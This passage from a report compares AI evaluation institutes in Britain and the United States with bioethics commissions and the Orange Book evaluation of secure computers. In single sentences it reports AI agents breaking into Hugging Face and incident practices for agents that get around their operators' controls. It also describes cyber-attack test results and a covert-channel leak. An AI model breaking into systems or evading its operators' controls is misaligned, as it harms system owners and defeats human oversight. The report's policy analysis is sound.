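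Weeks after Narayan's remark, the institute began to lose its early access to new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without showing it to the institute first. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute would not get Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic or GPT-6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI. Politico's sources said that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models abroad until American officials had tested them. Both companies launched the models on 22 September, so the request to wait probably meant that the institute got no access before release.

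The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, pointed out in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been able to use Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute had assumed that its access to models depended on its relations with companies, which had not broken down. Access also depended on relations between the British and American governments.

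Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he attributed this to weeks of work with the American government and the companies, including talks at the United Nations and at a meeting the King hosted in Scotland. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called the resumption a reversal of the White House ban. The interruption lasted about six weeks and did not change the underlying arrangement.

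It did, however, sharpen an argument about what the institute was for. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, since it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but has no power over them. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised the institute's record, including the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found before models were released, but thought a body built around early access to models had to prove its value in other ways.

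In an October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### The American centre under two new names

In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It also said the centre would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

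The centre continued to test models despite this apparent retreat. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed its focus on evaluating models and finding security flaws, and thought the remaining problem was a lack of resources and authority. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. That month it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities.

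The centre's stated remit changed more than its daily work. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026, it must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess rival countries' AI systems, guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Some of these tasks are new for a laboratory that began with safety, so the remit widened in that respect. But keeping a lead over other countries is a different problem from preventing harm at home, and the centre must now study both on the original $10 million.

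The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, stayed for three months, and then the head of NIST took over as acting director. Britain, by contrast, treats experience at AI companies as a strength in its testers. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares and stayed on as chair.

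### Which results the public can see

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave classified testing of models' hacking abilities to other agencies. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, identifies them as the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost a third of its staff. The NSA had done similar work in the 1980s, when it tested the security of commercial computers. The NSA's director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the results of the AI tests.

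A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told NIST's centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which linked the decision to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

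Some of the opposition was unexpected. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House in a letter to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

The second argument seems to have worked better than the first. In July the centre published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, comparing its resistance to attack with that of other Chinese systems (NIST, 2026). Six days later it published another assessment with the British institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) reports two tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

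The first test measured how far Kimi K3 got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 45%. The network had no defenders and was designed to contain a route for the attacker.

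Danger alone doesn't explain why the centre could publish these results but had to pause others. The assessment disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, information that might help criminals. Publishing this was partly defensible because Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download the model, so attackers could soon have discovered it themselves, whereas an American company can repair a closed model before outsiders learn of a weakness. But the choice of what to publish also suited a government that wanted American products to look better than Chinese ones, and the American models appear mostly as an unnamed group average.

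The centre had apparently stopped publishing how particular American models performed, but the Associated Press overstated this when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October the centre issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for incidents during the training and testing of AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they deal with agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. NIST was also inviting comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

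In the same Associated Press story, two former officials, speaking anonymously, made the more worrying claim that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would compromise the centre's independence by letting officials alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. Neither side had an example. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected more broadly that treating model safety as a matter of national security draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

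### The consortium and the network

In the United States, NIST renamed the AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026 and gave it a new scope. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* says that the consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, and that NIST had never published the group's meetings, goals or achievements. The consortium's work before and after the change therefore cannot be compared.

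The new consortium has six task groups, covering:

- testing and evaluation
- risks and impacts
- the science of evaluation and measurement
- bias and limitations of generative AI
- documentation
- chemical and biological security

The consortium reorganised under President Trump gave a group to bias, a subject that a Labour government in Britain removed from its institute's remit. Since then NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", short for super intelligence, because a presidential order requires agencies to use that term. By October the consortium also had a "Task Group 8", on monitoring and containing AI agents. The loss of the word "safety" is therefore a poor guide to the consortium's list of subjects, though the list doesn't prove that much research is going on.

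The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the American and British governments, which had already taken "safety" out of their own institutes' names. It also describes the part of the work that governments with different politics can most easily share. Japan, Singapore and the United States can compare ways of scoring a test without agreeing on which harms matter most, but a network built on such comparisons has less reason to discuss the harms.

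### Names, money and research

Changes of name, budget and research went in different directions in the two countries.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" in 2025 | Lost "Safety" in 2025; gained "Super Intelligence" in 2026 |
| Budget | £240 million from the government in 2025; about £66 million a year | $10 million in 2024; $10 million in 2026 |
| Subjects lost or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Risks that are not "demonstrable" |
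| Subjects added | Crime, persuasion, alignment theory | Foreign models, international competition, uncontrolled agents |
| Public results | Some published, much kept private | Guidance and reports on Chinese models continue |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

Ease of measurement doesn't explain well which subjects Britain dropped. Bias was easier to test for than loss of human control, but Britain dropped bias and kept loss of control, as the company frameworks did.

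Measurement affects how the institutes study the subjects they keep. A test on a simulated network with no defenders can show that a model can carry out an attack, but not how often it would succeed against a company watching for one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent booked the right flight and miss any serious mistakes it made along the way. The American remit goes further by making "demonstrable" a condition. A harm that builds up slowly across society, without any single model causing it, is hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, so it could go unstudied even if nobody at the centre decided it was unimportant.

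Elected governments made the biggest visible decisions. British ministers excluded bias from their institute's agenda, and White House officials paused the American reports. Elected governments are entitled to decide how to spend public money, and Britain's also funded the Alignment Project. Events could widen the agenda too. The American centre's remit mentions weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, yet the centre published guidance on uncontrolled agents about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

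Dependence on companies can also subtly affect what the institutes study. Testers who never learn how a company trained a model can't easily investigate why it behaves as it does, so they study what it can do instead. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. There is no public case of either institute dropping a study to please a company, but such a decision would leave little trace. OpenAI's support for the American centre shows that companies did not always want weaker testers. A large company may prefer one competent government laboratory to fifty state regulators, or to having no laboratory that the public trusts.

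The two governments' decisions therefore account for most of the lost research subjects and, in the American case, most of the secrecy. Limited access restricts the kind of explanation that testers can give. A law on access would help with that restriction, but it would not restore bias as a research subject, because a minister could exclude it just as easily from an institute with legal powers.

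### Who decides what counts as harm

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an independent body with legal powers to oversee AI. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wanted the body to cover risks to human rights throughout the industry, which would include discrimination. This would bring discrimination, which the AI Security Institute excludes, back under public oversight without requiring the institute to take it up.

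In November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are unacceptable, and the second is the lack of a legal right to see models. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or block a release. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide how much risk to accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

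This is close to Kyle's view that scientists should not act as politicians, but it adds a duty his speech left out, that politicians must then make the decisions. One weakness is that ministers can only set limits on risks they know about. If scientists study only the harms ministers have already named, neither group is responsible for finding new ones. The institute would need some freedom to choose its own questions, as it did when it studied political persuasion.

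The AI Security Institute already has some influence on government policy. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, at first treated AI as a side issue. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reported that by December he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks and to press for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. Two major reasons for the change were a cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits and a letter from institute officials, which he had no legal duty to read.

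## Bioethics and government advisory commissions

Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and biology raise. In the United States it began in the 1960s as an open-ended argument, mainly between scientists and theologians, about what people should do with powers such as genetic engineering. Within about twenty years it had become a profession, with seats on government commissions and a short list of principles that most of its members used. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John H. Evans attributes much of this change to the commissions. The book is probably the most direct study, in any field older than AI safety, of what happens to a debate when a government adopts it.

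Evans studied what people wrote about human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995. He used citation patterns to trace the participants' alliances and claims (Wolpe 2003, *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*), then examined how they argued. Citations are a fair measure of influence because writers tend to cite people whose support they want or whose arguments they have to answer. Ritola, in a review of *Playing God?*, reports that Evans divided the literature into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications, which kept the crowded later years from swamping the early ones. According to the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, a summary written while the project was under way, he also studied documents and interviews from two commissions, one run by the government and one by the United Methodist Church.

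Sorting arguments into kinds takes more judgement than counting citations, and the most serious objections to the book concern how he did it.

### Two ways to argue about an embryo

Evans calls an argument "thick" if it treats the ends as open to debate and asks whether an act is consistent with them. A "thin" argument takes the ends as given and looks for the most effective way to achieve them. He adapted the distinction from the sociologist Max Weber.

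Suppose a couple is likely to pass on a serious disease, and a doctor offers to alter the gene in their embryo. The child would pass the change on to later generations. Most American bioethicists would probably start with the same four principles they use to judge medical research.

| Principle | What it means in research | A question about the embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Informed consent | The parents can agree, but who can agree for their descendants? |
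| Beneficence | Benefits that justify the risks | How much illness would the change prevent? |
| Non-maleficence | Avoiding harm to the subject | How often does the procedure damage other genes? |
| Justice | Fair choice of subjects | Who would face the early risks, and who could afford the treatment later? |

This is a thin argument, and it can produce a definite answer. If screening embryos would spare the child the same disease at less risk, the couple should choose screening. If the procedure later becomes safer than screening, the answer changes, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

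A thick argument would start with whether parents should choose what their children inherit at all, and what living people owe to descendants who can't refuse. It doesn't have to end in a ban, because someone who thinks humanity should direct its own evolution is also arguing about ends. Some of the scientists who started the debate hoped to improve the species.

*A Critical History of Bioethics* (Evans, 2022) uses the same example to show what gets lost. Someone who thinks altering inherited genes is wrong in itself has to recast the objection as harm to some individual. Apart from safety, the best argument bioethicists found was that people who don't exist yet haven't consented. Evans considers this a poor way to express responsibility between generations, and he is right that it sounds odd, since nobody consents to the genes they are born with.

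But the thick objection may have faded because it was a bad one. *Human Nature Technologically Revisited* (1990) argues that there are no general secular grounds for calling such changes intrinsically wrong, and that the real obligations are prudence and care. If that is correct, the debate became thin because people tested the alternatives and rejected them.

### Why officials wanted a short list

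The early debate was about purposes. Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, called for more discussion of universal norms for "the human". Participants at one conference asked what kind of future people should want, as well as whether humanity would survive. Theologians had long regarded such questions as their own and challenged the scientists' right to answer them.

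The quarrel drew in the public and then Congress, which held hearings in 1968 on setting up a commission. McCullough (1972) reviewed genetic engineering for a House subcommittee, in response to what the covering letter called widespread concern. Also in 1972, Americans learned that the Public Health Service had left poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for 40 years to observe the disease.

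Scientists feared that politicians would start deciding which experiments they could do. According to Wolpe's summary of the book, they scaled back their claims and said they only wanted to relieve suffering. They also lobbied against regulation and steered the debate towards advisory commissions, which had little power. Congress created the first one in 1974 and told it to identify the basic principles for research on human beings.

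The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission presented them as values that Americans already shared, so it didn't have to show that they were the right ones. Tom Beauchamp, who worked for the commission, developed the approach into what bioethicists call principlism, which usually lists four principles.

Evans gives several reasons why this suited officials. Nobody elected them, so they can't appear to impose their own values. He asks readers to imagine the outcry if the director of the National Institutes of Health set policy by consulting personal moral beliefs. A short list also makes a decision look like a calculation that outsiders can follow. *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (Evans 2000), an earlier article, emphasizes this, arguing that people far from a problem want to be able to verify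 how somebody resolved it. The principles also fit liberal law, which lets people pursue their own good until they harm someone else, and doctors already accepted most of them.

The method then spread from the commission to research review boards and hospital ethics consultations. One textbook printed the principles on a pocket-sized card. Theologians who wanted to discuss ends had no reason to stay in a system where the ends were fixed, and professional bioethicists replaced them.

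The Louisville Institute's summary reports a preliminary finding that, along with religious arguments, whole styles of secular argument lost ground, including the claim that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Evans gives a later example from disability studies. A scholar might object that trials of cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of hearing, teach society to devalue bodily differences. A review board considers whether the individual volunteer has consented and might be hurt, so this objection falls outside its scope. Under federal rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of research. The scholar would do better to argue that a trial treats disabled people unequally, because justice is one of the principles the board applies.

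Evans says that people still debate ends in what he calls cultural bioethics, the arguments that philosophers and others address to the public and to each other. In the terms used for the other cases, the range of bioethics did not narrow much, but people who asked about ends lost their say over how the government framed the problem.

### Did the commissions do it?

Several reviewers thought Evans had found something real but explained it too neatly. Wolpe, who calls the book excellent if imperfect, objects that Evans counted only people who argued thinly as bioethicists. That would exclude Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost everyone in the field regards as founders. It would also make the claim that bioethicists avoid questions about ends true by definition.

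This objection mainly damages Evans's claim that one profession replaced another. If he sorted people into professions by how they argued, he can't use the result as evidence for that claim. He could still show that arguments about ends became rarer in later periods, whatever he called the people who made them.

Wolpe also doubts that the commissions invented this way of reasoning, since their language closely resembles that of the Nuremberg Code (1947) and the Declaration of Helsinki (1964), two international statements on medical experiments. But Evans's explanation requires only that the first commission gave the principles official standing, and that people then applied them to questions they weren't written for, such as genetic engineering.

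Ritola thinks Evans's distinction between thick and thin arguments is muddled. Evans often writes as if thick arguments concern what is right in itself and thin ones concern consequences, but someone who cares only about consequences can still argue about which ones are worth having. Ritola also points out that the phrase "playing God" never acquired a usable meaning. It could cover all human interference with nature, including farming, or only supernatural acts that nobody can perform. People may have ignored the phrase because it didn't help them decide anything.

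That is a fair criticism of a slogan, but it doesn't explain why responsibility to later generations also dropped out. Most people understand that idea well enough to use it in arguments about public debt or nuclear waste.

Another possibility is that the wider culture changed. According to Solomon (2014), *Bioethics and Culture*, the professions, churches and families lost authority during the 1960s just as medicine began to raise harder questions. Academic philosophers, who had mostly analysed moral language, were returning to practical disputes, encouraged by John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. These changes might have led a country to turn to secular experts even without any commissions.

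The best evidence for Evans's explanation is that principlism spread unevenly. By his account, it dominates research review and hospital consultation, is very strong in public policy, and is much weaker in cultural bioethics, where the audience is academics and the general public. Secularisation and the new moral philosophy affected all four areas, so if they were the main cause, principlism's strength in cultural bioethics should be closer to its strength in the other three.

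It is less clear how far anyone intended the result. Ritola describes it as a side effect of professions competing for control. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian who later served on a presidential council, reads Evans as showing that the change was deliberate and meant to protect science from public oversight. Scientists clearly wanted to avoid regulation, but that doesn't mean they foresaw how a list of principles would affect moral argument over the next thirty years.

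Wolpe's last objection is that commissions may be right to produce thin debate. He argues that in a liberal democracy, people should discuss ultimate ends in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers, and official bodies are better off staying out of it. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, complains that the public then pays for research whose purposes its representatives never discuss. Legislators refer the difficult questions to a commission, which then debates mainly means rather than ends. Wolpe's division of labour would work better if Congress discussed the questions that commissions leave alone, but Lammers thinks legislators fear getting embroiled in them and doubt their own expertise.

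### Ethics as a share of the genome budget

Ethics was adopted differently in the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. Its two American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, set aside 3% to 5% of their annual genome budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. This gave scholars outside government more money for such work than they had ever had, and probably widened the range of subjects they could study.

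Studying the "implications" of the genome project meant assuming that it would go ahead. A grant holder could study what employers might do with genetic tests, but the results would arrive too late to inform the decision to map the genome. The scholars also depended on grants from the agencies whose science they were examining.

Evaluators were more worried that the research had no reliable route into policy. In 1992, a House committee called for an independent body to review policy on genetic information. After another evaluation in 1996, the agencies dissolved the programme's working group, which had tried to both guide research and propose policy.

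The programme did have some influence. In 1995 its working group helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, and in 2008 Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. Many other people had campaigned for the law, so the programme's contribution is hard to measure. Discrimination also harms identifiable individuals, which made the problem easy to describe in terms that officials already used.

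### A council that reopened the question

In 2001 President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics, which was supposed to work differently. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), told the Council to undertake "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new biology. It was to set out competing moral positions in full and did not have to reach a consensus. Its members had to include people from philosophy, theology and the humanities as well as science, medicine and law.

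The order also said that the Council would not approve research projects or write regulations for agencies. Evans had argued that officials want fixed ends because they need rules they can apply. The Council had no rules to write, so its members could disagree about ends without delaying anything.

Leon Kass, a physician and humanities scholar, was the first chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics. He liked to call it a council on bioethics and not a council of bioethicists. Cohen and Levin, who had both worked for the Council, credit him in *Nothing to See Here* (2012) with looking for the deep human significance behind the debates of the day. The Council spent one session of its first meeting on a Nathaniel Hawthorne story in which a scientist kills his wife while trying to remove a blemish from her cheek.

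Meilaender, who served on the Council throughout, gives the fullest account of its work in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis. The Council's first major subject was cloning. Scientists had begun to distinguish "reproductive" cloning, which aims at a baby, from a "very different procedure" that produces stem cells for research. Meilaender asked the Stanford researcher Irving Weissman how anyone could tell the two cloned embryos apart in a laboratory. Weissman replied that a rifle is the same whether its owner means to shoot a person or a target, and that the purpose is what matters. The Council then spent almost an hour and a half on terminology. It settled on "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research", terms that made clear that both begin with the same act.

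In its July 2002 report, ten members favoured a moratorium on cloning for research and seven wanted to go ahead under regulation. Three of the ten joined the seven in opposing a permanent ban, so both sides could claim a majority of ten. Fourteen members added personal statements. The report recorded the disagreement honestly, but it would have frustrated an official looking for an instruction.

*Beyond Therapy* (2003) departed further from ordinary commission work by discussing the desire for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls, and by making no policy recommendations. Members of the President's Council on Bioethics hoped the report would change how people thought, an effect Carol Weiss called conceptual use.

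Debating goals sometimes had practical value. In a 2005 report, the Council examined four proposals for obtaining versatile stem cells without destroying embryos. One was roughly the method that later worked, turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells. There is no sign that the report led to the discovery, but the Council considered the method because it took seriously the objection to destroying embryos, which many researchers saw only as an obstacle.

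### Critics and dismissal

Many established bioethicists disliked the Council from the start. On the day it first met, Arthur Caplan called it "a council of clones", meaning copies of Kass, though its votes on research cloning suggest otherwise. Ruth Macklin, another prominent bioethicist, attacked what she saw as a conservative movement that replaced evidence and argument with metaphors and slogans. She also argued that "dignity", a word the Council often used, was vague and added nothing to existing principles such as respect for persons.

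The Council answered with *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a 555-page collection of essays. The psychologist Steven Pinker reviewed it in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (The New Republic, 2008). He observed that the new treatments did not raise the traditional concerns of bioethics, which he described as harming or coercing patients and research subjects. His observation illustrates Evans's argument, because Pinker treated the accepted list of concerns as a reason to be suspicious of any others.

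Macklin's complaint about vagueness deserves more weight. If commission members can't agree on what dignity forbids, they can't settle an argument by appealing to it. Autonomy and justice are also vague until someone applies them, but bioethicists had spent decades doing that. American bioethicists had done much less of this work on dignity.

The fight was also political. Bush had announced the Council in the same speech that limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research, so critics had reason to suspect that he wanted a philosophical justification for a decision he had already made. Jonathan Moreno had described a "great bioethics compromise" of earlier decades, in which bioethicists watched over new science and stayed polite to one another. Solomon doubts that the compromise ever reflected real agreement, and thinks the Council exposed disagreements that had always been there.

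Kass himself found it hard to say whether the Council had succeeded. In *Reflections on Public Bioethics* (2005), he suggested that attacks from left and right might be a sign of impact, "if only as an irritant".

On 10 June 2009 the Obama administration wrote to the Council's members that their service would end the next day, more than three months before the Council's term ran out. A press officer told the New York Times that the Council had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group" and that the new administration wanted practical policy options. Meilaender objected in The New Atlantis that some of the Council's reports had offered such options and that one had recommended legislation.

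New presidents often want their own advisers, and Bush's Council had followed a commission that Bill Clinton created, so the dismissal alone is weak evidence about whether governments can tolerate debate over ends. The stated reason is stronger evidence, because it is almost exactly the preference that Evans had described seven years earlier. A president could reopen debate over ends by choosing different members and asking for a different kind of report, but the next president could close it by dismissing those members by letter.

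An order of November 2009 created the replacement, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues. DRZE's *President’s Council on Bioethics*, a German reference page, describes the new body as focused on practical advice and records that no commission followed when its mandate expired in 2017. By then bioethics had lost much of its place in national politics, as Levin (2018) observes in *What Happened to Bioethics?*

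Meanwhile, religious believers whom professional bioethicists ignored had found other ways to be heard. A Commonweal review of one of Evans's later books describes how activists began to compete with bioethicists for influence over policy on subjects such as embryonic stem cells, and how interest-group politics increasingly dominated the debate. Activists were free to argue about ends, but they had even less reason than a divided council to present the other side's case.

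## Government evaluation of secure computers

The US military paid for much of the research in computer security from the beginning, whereas scientists and theologians were arguing about bioethics before Congress took an interest in it. In the 1970s the Department of Defense funded researchers to design computers that could keep secrets. In 1983 it published criteria for secure computers and began grading commercial products against them. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, argues that this diverted a lot of research effort into "blind alleys". Lipner had reviewed the criteria before publication, and he later cancelled one of the most ambitious products designed to meet them.

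### Keeping secrets on a shared computer

Early computers ran one person's program at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use a single machine at once from separate terminals, so its memory held different users' programs and data at the same time. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how universities tried to stop one program from overwriting another but cared much less about who could read what. In 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that classified work also needed protection against unauthorized reading.

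Five years later Roger Schell, an Air Force major, commissioned a panel of experts led by the consultant James Anderson. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because no computer could safely serve people with different security clearances. The "tiger teams" that the military hired to break into existing systems had always succeeded. The panel's 1972 report proposed an $8 million research programme centred on a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. Schell called the software that implements it a security kernel.

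Researchers then had to define what the kernel should enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula did this at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Suppose that Ana has Secret clearance, Ben has no clearance, and their computer holds a Top Secret war plan, a Secret flight schedule and an Unclassified canteen menu. If L stands for a person's clearance or a file's classification, the two main rules are:

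1. **No read up.** A person can read a file only if L(person) ≥ L(file). Ana can read the schedule and the menu but not the war plan. Ben can read only the menu.
2. **No write down.** Someone who is reading file A can write to file B only if L(B) ≥ L(A). While Ana has the schedule open, she can't change the menu.

Offices had never needed the second rule for paper, because they trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into public documents. Programs are harder to trust. Ana's text editor might contain hidden code that copies the schedule into the menu, where Ben can read it. This wouldn't break the first rule, since Ana may read the schedule and Ben may read the menu. The second rule blocks the copying without anyone having to inspect the editor.

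Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and obeys the rules at every step. An examiner would therefore only need to check that the kernel implemented the rules, rather than imagine every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that such a design was "penetration-proof".

On real computers, a program that printed files at every level had to break the second rule, so designers had to exempt it and show separately that it was trustworthy. Programs could also leak information without writing anything. A Top Secret program could open the menu to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An uncleared program could read the signal by trying to edit the menu, because the computer blocked changes to a file that another program was reading. Designers could slow such leaks but found they couldn't remove them all.

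The two rules also allow Ben to write to the war plan, even though he can't read it. A separate system of permissions could keep him out, but the main rules protected the plan's secrecy and not its accuracy.

### Seven classes

The Air Force's research programme lost its funding in 1976. Some senior officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Stephen Walker, who moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, took a different approach, in which the government would set criteria and companies would work out how to meet them in their ordinary products.

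Walker wanted to put the evaluation centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. When he told the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, in 1980, Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 and became the National Computer Security Center in 1985. The Bureau might have written different criteria, since it advised departments with few military secrets.

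Researchers greatly influenced the centre's criteria. Schell became its deputy director, and MITRE staff who had worked on the Air Force projects drafted early versions. The final criteria, known as the Orange Book, came out in 1983, and the Defense Department made a revised version its official standard in 1985. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) summarises what each class required. The last column of the table uses Lipner's figures, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

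| Class | Main requirements | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | Not listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and compulsory access rules | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model and attention to hidden leaks | 6 |
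| B3 | A small, tamperproof core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | The features of B3, plus mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The centre expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" and thought the interesting work began at B2. But 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below.

### Evaluators and vendors

Teams from the government and from federally funded research centres examined the products and had the final say. An early draft of the Orange Book had given examples of real or planned systems for each class, but the centre took them out, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. IBM's security product RACF had been an example for C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1, apparently because it didn't guarantee that a new file would contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this protection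 would slow the computer too much. A competing product included it and got a C2.

Evaluators and companies used an online forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries, to argue over questions such as whether login and auditing rules should apply to operators who could walk up to the machine and handle its disks. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own developers did not use.

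Evaluation could take years. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, went through five years of detailed evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, said that a company was usually three or four versions ahead by the time its product had been evaluated.

The National Research Council noticed a less obvious problem, that companies got no credit for security that went beyond the criteria or met them in an unexpected way. Lipner describes a company that controlled access to files by an unusual method. The evaluators made it build an extra tool to report people's access rights in a form the evaluators could understand. New ideas were allowed, but a company that used one had to do extra work to make it look familiar.

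### Aiming for the top class

The drafters of the criteria originally planned a class above A1 that would require proof that a product's actual code was correct. Figures that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote from an early project show why they postponed it. Highly trained specialists could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines. At that rate, verifying it would have taken one person between 1,700 and 5,000 working days, or roughly 7 to 20 years.

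A1 therefore required proof only that a product's design fitted the security model. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the main theorem-proving programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", since the programmers might have written something that didn't match the design. Neumann thought that proofs about code were pointless if the design was wrong, so it made sense to look for flaws in the design first. He was right about where to start, but Boyer and Moore's objection still applies, because customers would take the certificate as a verdict on the finished product.

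Very few customers bought A1 products. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company settled for B3.

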